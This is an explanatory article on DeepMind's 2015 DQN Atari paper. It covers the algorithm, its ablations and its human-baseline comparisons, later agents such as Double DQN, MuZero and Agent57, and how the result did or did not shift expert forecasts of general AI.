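# DeepMind's DQN paper (2015) and its effect on expectations of AI progress

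## How did DQN learn to play Atari games from the screen?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a computer program built by DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. It used the picture on the screen and the score to learn to play games for the Atari 2600, a home video console of the late 1970s. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported its results on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* on 26 February 2015. Their 2013 paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown a smaller version playing seven games.

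DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games. But it trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing DQN learned in Breakout could help it play Pong.

### Rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Tutorial*, Silver's 2016 lecture, describes the set-up as a loop. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a single number, the reward. In an Atari game, the action is a joystick position, with or without the fire button. The observation is the screen, and the reward is the change in the score. Nobody tells the agent which moves were good, and a point may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned it. Deep reinforcement learning uses a many-layered neural network to make the estimates or decisions.

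Most RL methods count later rewards for less than earlier ones. They multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, so that the total from time $t$ onwards is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

DQN used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, which reduces a reward's value by 1% for each decision it is delayed. The reduction compounds quickly because DQN made 15 decisions a second, one for every four frames at the console's 60 frames a second. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same total as counting the next 100 decisions in full and ignoring everything after them. Those 100 decisions take just under seven seconds of play. The discounting is gradual, so a point scored 100 decisions later still has about 37% of its value, while a point scored a minute later has about a hundredth of one percent.

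The Q-value of an action is the total discounted future reward expected after taking that action in a given situation. An agent that knew the true Q-values under best play, written $Q^*$, could play optimally by always picking the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues plotted DQN's estimated Q-values during a stretch of Pong. While the ball was still some way from DQN's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7. As the ball came closer, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have missed the ball and lost a point.

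The true Q-values obey a rule, the Bellman equation, which ties each one to the values one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that follows and $s'$ the next situation. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The equation also suggests a way to learn these values, which is to start with arbitrary guesses, play, and repeatedly move the left side towards the right.

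The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an Atari 2600 emulator with a common interface for learning programs. Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), and it gave access to hundreds of games designed to challenge people. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), having so many games was meant to test general competency, so that a program tailored to one game would gain little. Atari games were also convenient. In *DQN and Atari Games* (2025), his course slides at Duke University, Parr notes that the machine is easy to simulate, the graphics are too crude to make recognition hard, and the controller has one button and an eight-way stick. The stick's eight directions and centre position, each with the button up or down, make 18 possible actions.

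### Why Q-learning and neural networks had not mixed

DQN's main components all predated it. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, keeps a table with one entry for each situation and action, and moves each entry a little towards the Bellman target after every step. With a table, this provably converges on the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the adjustments shrink over time. But there are too many possible Atari screens to fit in a table. Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon, estimated values with a neural network instead. With some hand-chosen input features and about a million games against itself, it reached the level of the best human players. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers went so badly that many researchers attributed TD-Gammon's success to the dice in backgammon. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy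 showed that estimates of this kind can diverge, growing without limit, when the approximator is nonlinear. According to Parr, most of the field went back to linear functions of hand-made features. Two methods from before DQN partly addressed the problem. Long-Ji Lin trained small networks on stored experience in the early 1990s. Martin Riedmiller, who later co-wrote both DQN papers, introduced neural fitted Q-iteration in 2005, which was stable but needed more computation per update as the data set grew.

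Mnih and colleagues named three causes of the instability. Successive screens are almost identical, so a network that trains on play in the order it happens gets long runs of near-duplicates. A small change in the Q-values can change which action looks best, and so change the data the agent gathers next. The network being trained also produces its own training target, so every correction shifts the target too. DQN uses experience replay and a target network to address these problems.

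### The 2015 algorithm, step by step

DQN starts from the console's picture, 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on odd frames and others only on even ones, so the program first takes the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames. It then converts the result to grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single picture cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the network's input is a stack of the last four, taken every fourth frame and spanning about a fifth of a second.

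The stack goes into a convolutional network, a design borrowed from image recognition. Each convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors, or filters, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. DQN has three of these layers:

- 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, moving four pixels at a time
- 64 filters of 4 by 4, moving two at a time
- 64 filters of 3 by 3, moving one at a time

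The next layer has 512 units, each connected to every output of the third layer. The final layer outputs a Q-value for each available action, and the number of actions ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game. Some earlier designs took the action as an input and needed a separate pass through the network for each one, while DQN computes all the Q-values in a single pass.

The program picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. The random choices let it discover actions that are better than the one it currently rates highest. DeepMind lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and kept it there. The program repeats each chosen action for four frames of the game.

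At each step, DQN recorded the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Experience replay means keeping these records and training on random samples of them. DQN's memory held the latest million, and each update drew 32 at random. Consecutive steps therefore rarely appeared in the same batch, and a sudden change in the agent's behaviour altered the training data only gradually. Replay also let DQN reuse its records. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017), a reproduction from Brown University, reports that the original code made one update for every four steps. With 32 draws per four new records, each record was drawn eight times on average before it dropped out of memory. Most of the records came from earlier versions of the network, which played differently. Q-learning can still use them because its target is based on the best next action,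 whatever the agent actually did next.

Training reduces the following quantity, the loss, by small adjustments to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the target, and the last is the network's current estimate. Suppose that a move earned a reward of 1, that the best Q-value in the next situation is 5, and that the network currently rates the move at 4.2. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the error is 5.95 − 4.2 = 1.75. DQN then clips the error to lie between −1 and 1, so it updates the weights as if the error were 1. Without this limit, a single extreme estimate could change the weights by a large amount. If the episode had ended with that move, there would be no next situation, so the target would be just the reward of 1, and the error of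 −3.2 would be clipped to −1.

The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for the weights of the target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the values the main network is trained to match. DQN refreshed the copy every 10,000 updates, according to *CNNs and Deep Q Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Tan and Brunskill (2018). *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) converts this interval to 160,000 frames of the game, or about 44 minutes of play. Between refreshes the targets stay fixed, which makes training close to an ordinary fitting problem.

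For a decade, researchers poorly understood why periodically refreshing the target network works and how long to wait between refreshes. In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) treat each refresh as an approximate application of the Bellman equation, which the updates in between make more accurate. Early in training, a rough approximation still moves the estimates in the right direction. Later, the estimates are nearly right and only an accurate step improves them. The interval should therefore grow geometrically as learning proceeds, and they prove that any constant interval requires more samples by a logarithmic factor. Their proof covers only tabular Q-learning, which avoids the instability peculiar to neural networks, but lengthening the intervals also steadied a deep network in their Lunar Lander experiment. These results suggest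 that DQN's fixed interval of 10,000 updates was workable but probably not the best choice.

Atari games score on very different scales, and a learning rate that suits one scale fails on another. DeepMind therefore used reward clipping, which counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, whatever its size. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this left the agent unable to distinguish large rewards from small ones.

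In games with several lives, DQN's training also treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, after which no more reward could come. The Nature article mentions this in one sentence, but Roderick and colleagues found it essential. On Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent without it did markedly worse throughout training, and on Breakout it learned more slowly and ended up more erratic. DQN therefore had slightly more to go on than pixels and score, although most human players already know that losing a life is bad.

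Mnih and colleagues report training DQN for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames last less than ten days, so the two figures agree only if "frame" means one that the agent saw. The agent saw every fourth frame, which makes 200 million frames of the actual game. Roderick and colleagues interpreted the figure the same way, and needed about ten and a half days per game to run DeepMind's code on their own machine. A systematic search for good settings would have taken too much computation, so DeepMind's team tuned them informally on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them the same for the other 44.

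### What changed between 2013 and 2015

The 2013 agent already used experience replay, reward clipping, a stack of four frames as input, and one output per action. The 2015 version was mostly a bigger network trained for longer, and its main new idea was the target network.

| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the targets | The network in training | Separate target network |
| Convolutional layers | 2 (16 and 32 filters) | 3 (32, 64 and 64 filters) |
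| Units in the last hidden layer | 256 | 512 |
| Adjustable weights, for 18 actions | About 0.7 million | About 1.7 million |
| Training frames, as the papers count them | 10 million | 50 million |
| Games | 7 | 49 |

(The weight counts follow from the layer sizes.) Error clipping also appears only in the 2015 description. The 2013 agent looked at every fourth frame in all games except Space Invaders, where it looked at every third because the lasers blink at a rate that hid them at the longer interval. The 2015 agent, which merges pairs of frames, used an interval of four frames in every game.

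Mnih and colleagues reported in 2013 that none of their runs diverged, even though they used no target network. The target network therefore cannot have been what first made deep Q-learning possible.

### Which parts mattered

DeepMind tested this by switching parts off. On five games, the team trained agents with both replay and the target network, with only one of them, and with neither. It also trained an agent that kept both but had a single linear layer in place of the deep network. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, a fifth of the full length, at three learning rates, and the team recorded the highest average score. Brunskill (2019) lists the results in *Lecture 6* of her Stanford course, and Parr's figures for the deep networks match hers to within a point.

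| Game | Linear, with both | Deep, with neither | Deep, target network only | Deep, replay only | Deep, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay or the target network, the deep network did no better than the linear agent on Breakout and Space Invaders, and clearly worse on the other three games. Replay made the larger difference in every game except Seaquest. On Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, replay alone achieved at least three quarters of the full score, while the target network alone achieved about a third at most. On Seaquest, the target network alone beat replay alone, but neither came near the score of the two together. In all five games,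 using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

These comparisons probably overstate the complete agent's advantage somewhat. DeepMind had chosen the settings to suit the complete agent, using a list of games that includes three of these five, and tried only three learning rates for the stripped-down versions. But unfair tuning is unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 317 to 3.

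The table is less informative about why replay helps, because switching it off removes both the shuffling of the data and its repeated use. Silver described later agents that have no replay memory and instead play many copies of a game in parallel, which makes the data varied from the start. He called this a viable alternative, which suggests that a deep network needs the shuffling more than the repeated use.

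Even the complete agent was only relatively stable. Roderick and colleagues roughly matched DeepMind's published scores, with 19.7 on Pong (DeepMind reported 18.9), 339 on Breakout (401) and 6,309 on Seaquest (5,286). But they saw performance collapse and recover during training. A Breakout agent could average over 400 and then, after another long stretch of training, about 200.

DQN learns to estimate the value of each action and only indirectly learns how to play, so its play can get worse even as its estimates improve. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 3, and the network estimates them at 0 and 1. Both estimates are far off, but the agent still picks the better action. If training then corrects the first estimate to 2 and leaves the second at 1, the network is more accurate, but the agent now picks the worse action. In many Atari situations, the values of different actions are very close,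 so small errors are enough to make the agent choose wrongly. DeepMind therefore saved the version of the network that had tested best during training.

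## Did DQN play at a human level, and what did later systems add?

DQN outscored a professional games tester on 23 of 49 Atari games and scored almost nothing on several others. Whether that counts as "human-level control" depends on the threshold chosen and the tester's skill.

The 2013 agent's results were just as uneven. In tests by Mnih and colleagues, it beat an expert player at three of seven games. The table compares those results with the 2015 scores, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reprints in full.

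| Game | DQN, 2013 | Human, 2013 | DQN, 2015 | Human, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 | 6,846 | 5,775 |
| Breakout | 168 | 31 | 401 | 32 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 | 302 | 310 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 | 19 | 9 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10,596 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 | 5,286 | 20,182 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 | 1,976 | 1,652 |

The human scores changed almost as much as DQN's between the 2013 and 2015 papers. On Space Invaders, the 2015 agent beat that year's human tester but scored only about half as much as the 2013 player. The two human figures are not strictly comparable, since the 2013 figure is a median and the 2015 figure is an average over games of at most five minutes. Still, "human level" is a loose standard if the human score can halve between two papers from the same company.

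### Where to set the bar

To compare games with different scoring, DeepMind used a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

On Pong, random play lost by 20.7 points on average, the tester won by 9.3 and DQN won by 18.9. DQN was therefore 39.6 points better than random play and the tester was 30 points better, so DQN's margin over random play was 132% of the tester's.

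Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human level, and DQN reached that on 29 of the 49 games. A cut-off of 100% excludes six of those (Enduro, Fishing Derby, Up and Down, Ice Hockey, Q*bert and H.E.R.O.) and leaves 23, or 47%. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) quoted that 47% to AI researchers in the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* A cut-off of 50% would raise the count to 37, about three quarters of the games. DQN's median score was 93.5%, so "comparable to the tester" is a fair description of the typical game, but not of the whole set, because eight games were below 20%.

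The average, 241%, is much less informative because nearly half of it comes from Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Boxing the tester scored 4.3 and random play 0.1, so every 4.2 points DQN gained added another 100% to its result for that game.

The evidence that DQN outperformed earlier learning programs is stronger than the evidence that it played at a human level. It beat the best of those programs on 43 of the 49 games without the hand-designed features they used.

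### How fair was the comparison?

DQN was compared with one human tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for up to five minutes each time, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. DQN had no sound either, so that condition was fair. But two hours of practice is not enough to become an expert, and the tester averaged 32 points on Breakout, where the maximum is 864.

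DQN had trained on each game for about 38 days of play, roughly 460 times the tester's practice. It also faced no time pressure, because the emulator waits for its decision before drawing the next frame. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that plays with a camera and a real joystick, and measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds between a signal on the screen and the joystick's response. That is close to a typical human reaction time. DQN made a new decision every 67 milliseconds and its moves took effect at once, which is a considerable advantage in Pong or Boxing.

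DQN scored lower on a harder test, in which researchers at DeepMind started each game from one of 100 points in a human expert's play and let it run for up to 30 minutes. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that DQN's median fell from 93.5% to 47.5%, and by their figures only 19 games stayed above 75%. On Asterix, its score fell from 6,012 points to 124, less than random play earns. Some of the overall fall is due to the longer time limit, since a person who can stay alive uses the extra minutes to earn more points (the human score on Seaquest doubled). But on Asterix, DQN seems to have played well only in situations it had reached by itself.

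That raises the suspicion that DQN had memorised its games. The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same button presses from the same start always produce the same game. A program could in principle learn a winning sequence without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) emphasised this problem in the journal version of *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* and recommended "sticky actions", which make the emulator ignore the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeat the previous action. Researchers have widely adopted this method.

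Pure memorisation cannot explain DQN's scores, though. DeepMind began each test game with a random number of idle moves and had the agent take a random action one time in twenty. At 15 decisions a second, that is more than one random action every two seconds, so a fixed sequence of moves would soon stop matching what was happening in the game. DQN was reacting to the screen, but in a narrower range of situations than a person can handle.

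In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff and colleagues criticized the human baseline and proposed measuring agents against human world records instead. They found that even a much stronger successor of DQN fell far short of the record on most games. Video Pinball is the extreme case. DQN's 42,684 points are 2,539% on the tester's scale, but 0.03% on a scale set by the record they list, about 89 million. Record-holders may play for many hours, and no agent can match them in five minutes, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit. Their argument shows that "superhuman" was the wrong word for beating this tester, though not that DQN was worse than an ordinary player.

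### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester averaged 4,367. The player explores a labyrinth of rooms and earns no points until collecting a key in the opening room. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, list the steps to reach it: climb down two ladders, cross the screen over a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder.

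DQN explores by pressing random buttons, and it can learn only from rewards it has found. Suppose the trip to the key depended on 30 decisions, and half of the actions were acceptable each time. Random play would then succeed about once in a billion attempts, and DQN made only 50 million decisions during training. Until the first success, every reward in its memory is zero, so the Q-values contain no information about which way to go. Standing still also has no penalty, whereas an idle player in Breakout or Pong quickly loses the ball, which gives the agent something to learn from.

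Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained DQN's trouble with Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man differently, telling the Associated Press (2015) that these games need more planning ahead. In Montezuma's Revenge, planning matters later, but exploration is the first obstacle. When Hosu and Rebedea started training games from 100 checkpoints saved from a human player's run, some close to a reward, an otherwise nearly unchanged DQN began to score. Better starting points would not have helped so much if an inability to plan had been the whole problem.

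Hosu and Rebedea point out that a person who has never seen the game already knows what keys are for and, when standing on a ladder, tries up and down rather than pressing buttons at random.

### Do people learn in a different way?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and three colleagues based a general criticism of DQN on this difference. Their example was Frostbite, in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo and must get inside before freezing. DQN scored 328 points to the tester's 4,335, despite hundreds of times as much play. Lake and colleagues argued that people do well so quickly because they build a model of the game's objects, causes and goals. This also lets them take on a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last possible moment. DQN in effect learns which actions to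 prefer for one goal, so it would have to train again for each new one.

One objection to comparing two hours with 38 days is that the tester brought decades of experience with objects, ladders and other video games, while the network started from random weights. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such experience matters by redrawing a simple platform game so that its ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognizable. People took many times longer to finish the redrawn game. Lake and colleagues could accept this, since they argued that machines need such knowledge too, whether built in or learned.

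The low score on Frostbite was weaker evidence than it first seemed. With the same amount of play and no model of the game, a tuned version of DQN's immediate successor scored 33% on the harder test, compared with DQN's 2%. Much of DQN's failure came from inaccurate Q-values and poor settings. The argument about new goals has held up better, because faster learning does not address it.

### From Double DQN to Agent57

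That successor was Double DQN. DQN's training target uses the highest Q-value in the next situation, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. With 18 actions that is 0.89, even though the errors average zero. The target then passes the excess back to earlier situations.

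Double DQN lets the main network choose the next action and has the target network value it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

If the main network overrates an action by chance, the other copy of the network is less likely to overrate it too. Double DQN needs no extra weights or play, and it raised the median human-normalized score from 93.5% to 114.7%. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores had dropped during training just as its estimates rose sharply, and Double DQN largely fixed this. Overestimation therefore caused some of the instability that researchers had attributed to neural networks.

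A3C (2016), also from DeepMind, replaced the replay memory with parallel games and trained a network to choose actions directly. Rainbow (2017) combined Double DQN with five other improvements and passed DQN's final median score after about 7 million frames, compared with DQN's 200 million. Machado and colleagues write that the number of papers using the Atari test suite "exploded", and they name DQN as the best-known result.

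The Atari work also influenced research on board games. Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* (2020) that games researchers had widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that the 2013 agent shocked them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined deep reinforcement learning with a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. It learned first from human games. The Atari work mainly contributed evidence that deep networks and reinforcement learning could work together, and AlphaGo did not use DQN's algorithm. MuZero (2019) later applied tree search to Atari, using a model of each game that it had learned itself.

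Even MuZero did not solve the hardest games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MuZero exceeded the human baseline on 49 of 57 games after 200 million frames, and on only 51 after 20 billion, a hundred times as much play.

Agent57, which DeepMind published in March 2020, was the first agent to pass the human baseline on all 57 games (the original 49 and eight more), much sooner than surveyed researchers had forecast. It is still a Q-learning agent with a replay memory, but it also gets a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives it something to learn from before it finds the first key. It trains a family of strategies that differ in how much they explore and how heavily they weigh later rewards and penalties, and it learns which to use at each stage of training. Weighing later penalties matters in Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates arrives at the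 end of the run. At DQN's discount rate, a penalty a minute away counts for almost nothing. *Agent57* (2020) reports an average score of −4,203 on Skiing, compared with −14,576 for the best of three rival agents.

That result took about 78 billion frames per game, or some 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, DeepMind's MEME agent, the subject of *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, needed 390 million frames, or about 75 days. After 200 million frames, the amount DQN was trained on, MEME averaged 861,781 points on Asterix, compared with DQN's 6,012. Few of the early limits therefore came from a lack of training data. But both later agents beat the same modest kind of baseline used for DQN, and the objection about world records applies to them too.

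### Human-level scores from two hours of play

A separate line of research gave agents only as much practice as the human tester had. Its standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game. In 2021 Tsinghua University's EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, became the first agent whose median score across these games exceeded human level. It came close to the fully trained DQN's overall performance with one five-hundredth of the data. In 2023 BBF, from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators, did about as well without planning. BBF is a direct descendant of DQN with a bigger network, many more updates per frame and periodic resets of part of its weights.

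These agents start from random weights, with no built-in knowledge of ladders or keys, so their results weaken the claim that learning this fast requires human-like knowledge. However, the 26 games exclude Montezuma's Revenge, and the two hours don't include the many earlier runs on the same games that researchers used to choose the designs and settings.

Training one agent to play many games has proved harder than training a separate agent for each. DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), used a single network for Atari, robotics and conversation. It beat the average human on 23 Atari games, and a version trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. Both learned by imitating recordings of expert agents, each of which had already learned a single game through reinforcement learning.

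### What language models inherited

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents on people's judgements of which of two short clips showed better play. AI companies later used the same approach to tune chatbots, and reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models.

Reinforcement learning for language models keeps DQN's general idea, in which a deep network tries things, receives a reward and changes its behaviour, but drops most of DQN's specific techniques. The usual methods are closer to A3C, because they make whole answers more or less likely according to the reward rather than estimating a Q-value for every possible next word. They mostly learn from newly written answers, without a large store of old ones. Many keep a frozen copy of the network, but they use it to stop the model from drifting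 too far from where it started, whereas DQN used its copy to compute training targets.

The most important difference may be that a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. It therefore gets some answers right from the start and receives rewards it can learn from, while DQN got no rewards to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Atari in 2025 and 2026

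Now that agents have beaten the human baseline on every game, researchers mostly use Atari to study learning itself. Some are still fixing flaws in DQN. Nagarajan, White and Machado point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) that Double DQN can't completely remove the overestimation because one of its two networks is an old copy of the other, which makes them too alike. Their method trains two separate sets of Q-values and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

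Language models can also play the games directly by looking at frames and naming an action. When Nicholas Waytowich and colleagues tried this in *Atari-GPT* (2024), the models scored well below people and trained agents. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Javed and colleagues, at John Carmack's company Keen Technologies, used a robot that plays Atari games by moving an unmodified Atari joystick while a camera watches a small screen. The games still run on an emulator. Like DQN, the learning program uses a replay memory, a target network and rewards of +1 and −1. It improved on all six games they tried, in about five and a half hours each, and the games kept running whether or not the program was ready.

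They then moved the trained programs to a second robot of the same design, and scores fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle still moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

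## How did the result change expectations of AI progress?

The Atari result impressed many people, but few are on record as expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner because of it. AGI means AI that can do almost everything people can do intellectually. Surveys of AI researchers also show no jump in expectations attributable to DQN. In 2016, surveyed researchers did make forecasts about Atari itself, with DQN as the reference point, but those forecasts have proved surprisingly hard to score.

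### What people said at the time

DeepMind presented the work as a step towards general intelligence. Mnih and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that they wanted one algorithm that could develop a wide range of skills, which they called "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". In the announcement, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's team described DQN as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could handle varied tasks from raw pixels. "General" was a fair description of the algorithm, but each trained network played only one game.

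By the time the 2015 paper appeared, Google had owned DeepMind for a year. News of the purchase broke on 26 January 2014, about five weeks after the first DQN paper. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), Google paid a reported £400 million "shortly after" DeepMind demonstrated its game-playing software. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) quotes the news site Re/code, whose sources said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, led the deal himself and that it was largely a way to acquire talent. Two months after the news broke, Page showed the Atari agent at the TED conference. According to the transcript on digitalcast.jp, he described it pinning down its opponent in Boxing, asked the audience to imagine the same intelligence applied to their schedules, and called DeepMind one of the most exciting things he had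 seen in a long time.

So the agent clearly impressed the man who made the decision, but it is less certain that it caused the purchase. A deal of that size is unlikely to have started and finished within five weeks of the paper, although Google may have seen the software earlier. Another possible trigger is that Elon Musk had bragged to Page about his own investment in DeepMind, as reported in a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Demis Hassabis. Facebook was also bidding, and offered more money. Google was probably buying a team, with the Atari games as the best evidence of what that team could do.

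Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had one of the strongest reactions. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The magazine reported that DQN had learned to beat people "in a matter of hours", but it had about 38 days of play on each game, which makes the comparison with a newborn somewhat less alarming.

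Russell also thought DQN lacked the ability to plan in large units. He estimated that a person performs roughly 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and manages this by planning in units such as "take a taxi" or "get a Ph.D.," while DQN could choose only individual joystick moves. He thought this was why it failed at games in which a person would think "unlock the door" and then fetch the key. He said that if researchers solved two or three problems like that one, it was not clear to him that any major obstacle would remain before human-level AI.

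Russell's list was short, but he put no date on it. Atari also turned out to be weak evidence that AI needs larger units of action, the problem he named. Agent57 later beat the human baseline, set by a games tester, even on Montezuma's Revenge, with its keys and locked doors, while still choosing one joystick move at a time. Planning a career may well require larger units of action.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the Australian research centre NICTA, was more cautious. In an article the World Economic Forum later published as *Why machines playing computer games is so significant*, he was impressed that the program started with no knowledge of bats, balls or lasers. But he argued that deep learning suited tasks people do without much thought, and doubted it would be as good at high-level reasoning, such as proving difficult theorems or scheduling an airline's planes. He expected a backlash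 within a few years, once investors saw the technique's limits. His doubt about theorems has not held up. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepMind's founders also tried to lower expectations. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) noted that some people had begun to predict that human-level AI was just around the corner. "It's not," they wrote, and expected the remaining problems to take a generation of talented researchers. Late that year, according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*, Hassabis said that human-level AI was "many decades away". He had reason to sound calm, since Stephen Hawking had recently warned that AI could end the human race. In an earlier interview quoted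 by 9to5Google, Hassabis had joked that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, but added that "we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

Shane Legg, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, seems not to have changed his forecast. Fortune (2025) reports that he has given 2028 as his median date for AGI "for decades". Hassabis did change his forecast, and by March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, but a decade of other advances had followed his 2015 estimate.

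Few people left dated statements saying that the Atari result made them expect AGI sooner. Musk made a similar statement in a November 2014 comment on the website Edge, though he mentioned DeepMind and not the Atari games. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving, and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five to ten years.

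Another near miss is *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, a 2016 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI timelines. The post discusses a talk in which Hassabis set the goal of an AI that can do everything a rat can do. The author argued that reaching this goal within a couple of years would justify "radically moving forward expectations" of AI development. This claim is about a future system, and it treats Atari as one success among several. One commenter objected that a computer can simulate Atari and Go perfectly, which gave DeepMind as much training data as it wanted, while most real problems come with very little. Another replied that neural networks might learn from the libraries' worth of text and billions of hours of video on the internet, which is roughly what AI companies later had them do.

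### What the surveys can show

No survey asked researchers the same question just before and just after the DQN result, so none measures its effect on their expectations. The nearest series starts in 2016, when Grace and colleagues collected answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

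| Survey | Respondents | Year by which HLMI had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

(The 2019 survey used an easier definition, under which machines need to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.)

The forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included Agent57 and the language model GPT-3. It then moved by 13 years over the next year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a single product changed researchers' expectations, it is much more likely to have been ChatGPT than any game-playing agent.

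This does not quite rule out an effect of DQN, because the 2016 respondents had already had a year to absorb the *Nature* paper. Older surveys are the only way to check, and they suggest that forecasts moved later. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys going back to 1972, most of which put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, while most of those since 2016 have put it between 2040 and 2070. Part of that delay comes from stricter definitions. The definition that Grace and colleagues adapted from an earlier survey had required only that machines could do most professions as well as a typical human. Even so, the surveys show little sign of a shift towards earlier dates.

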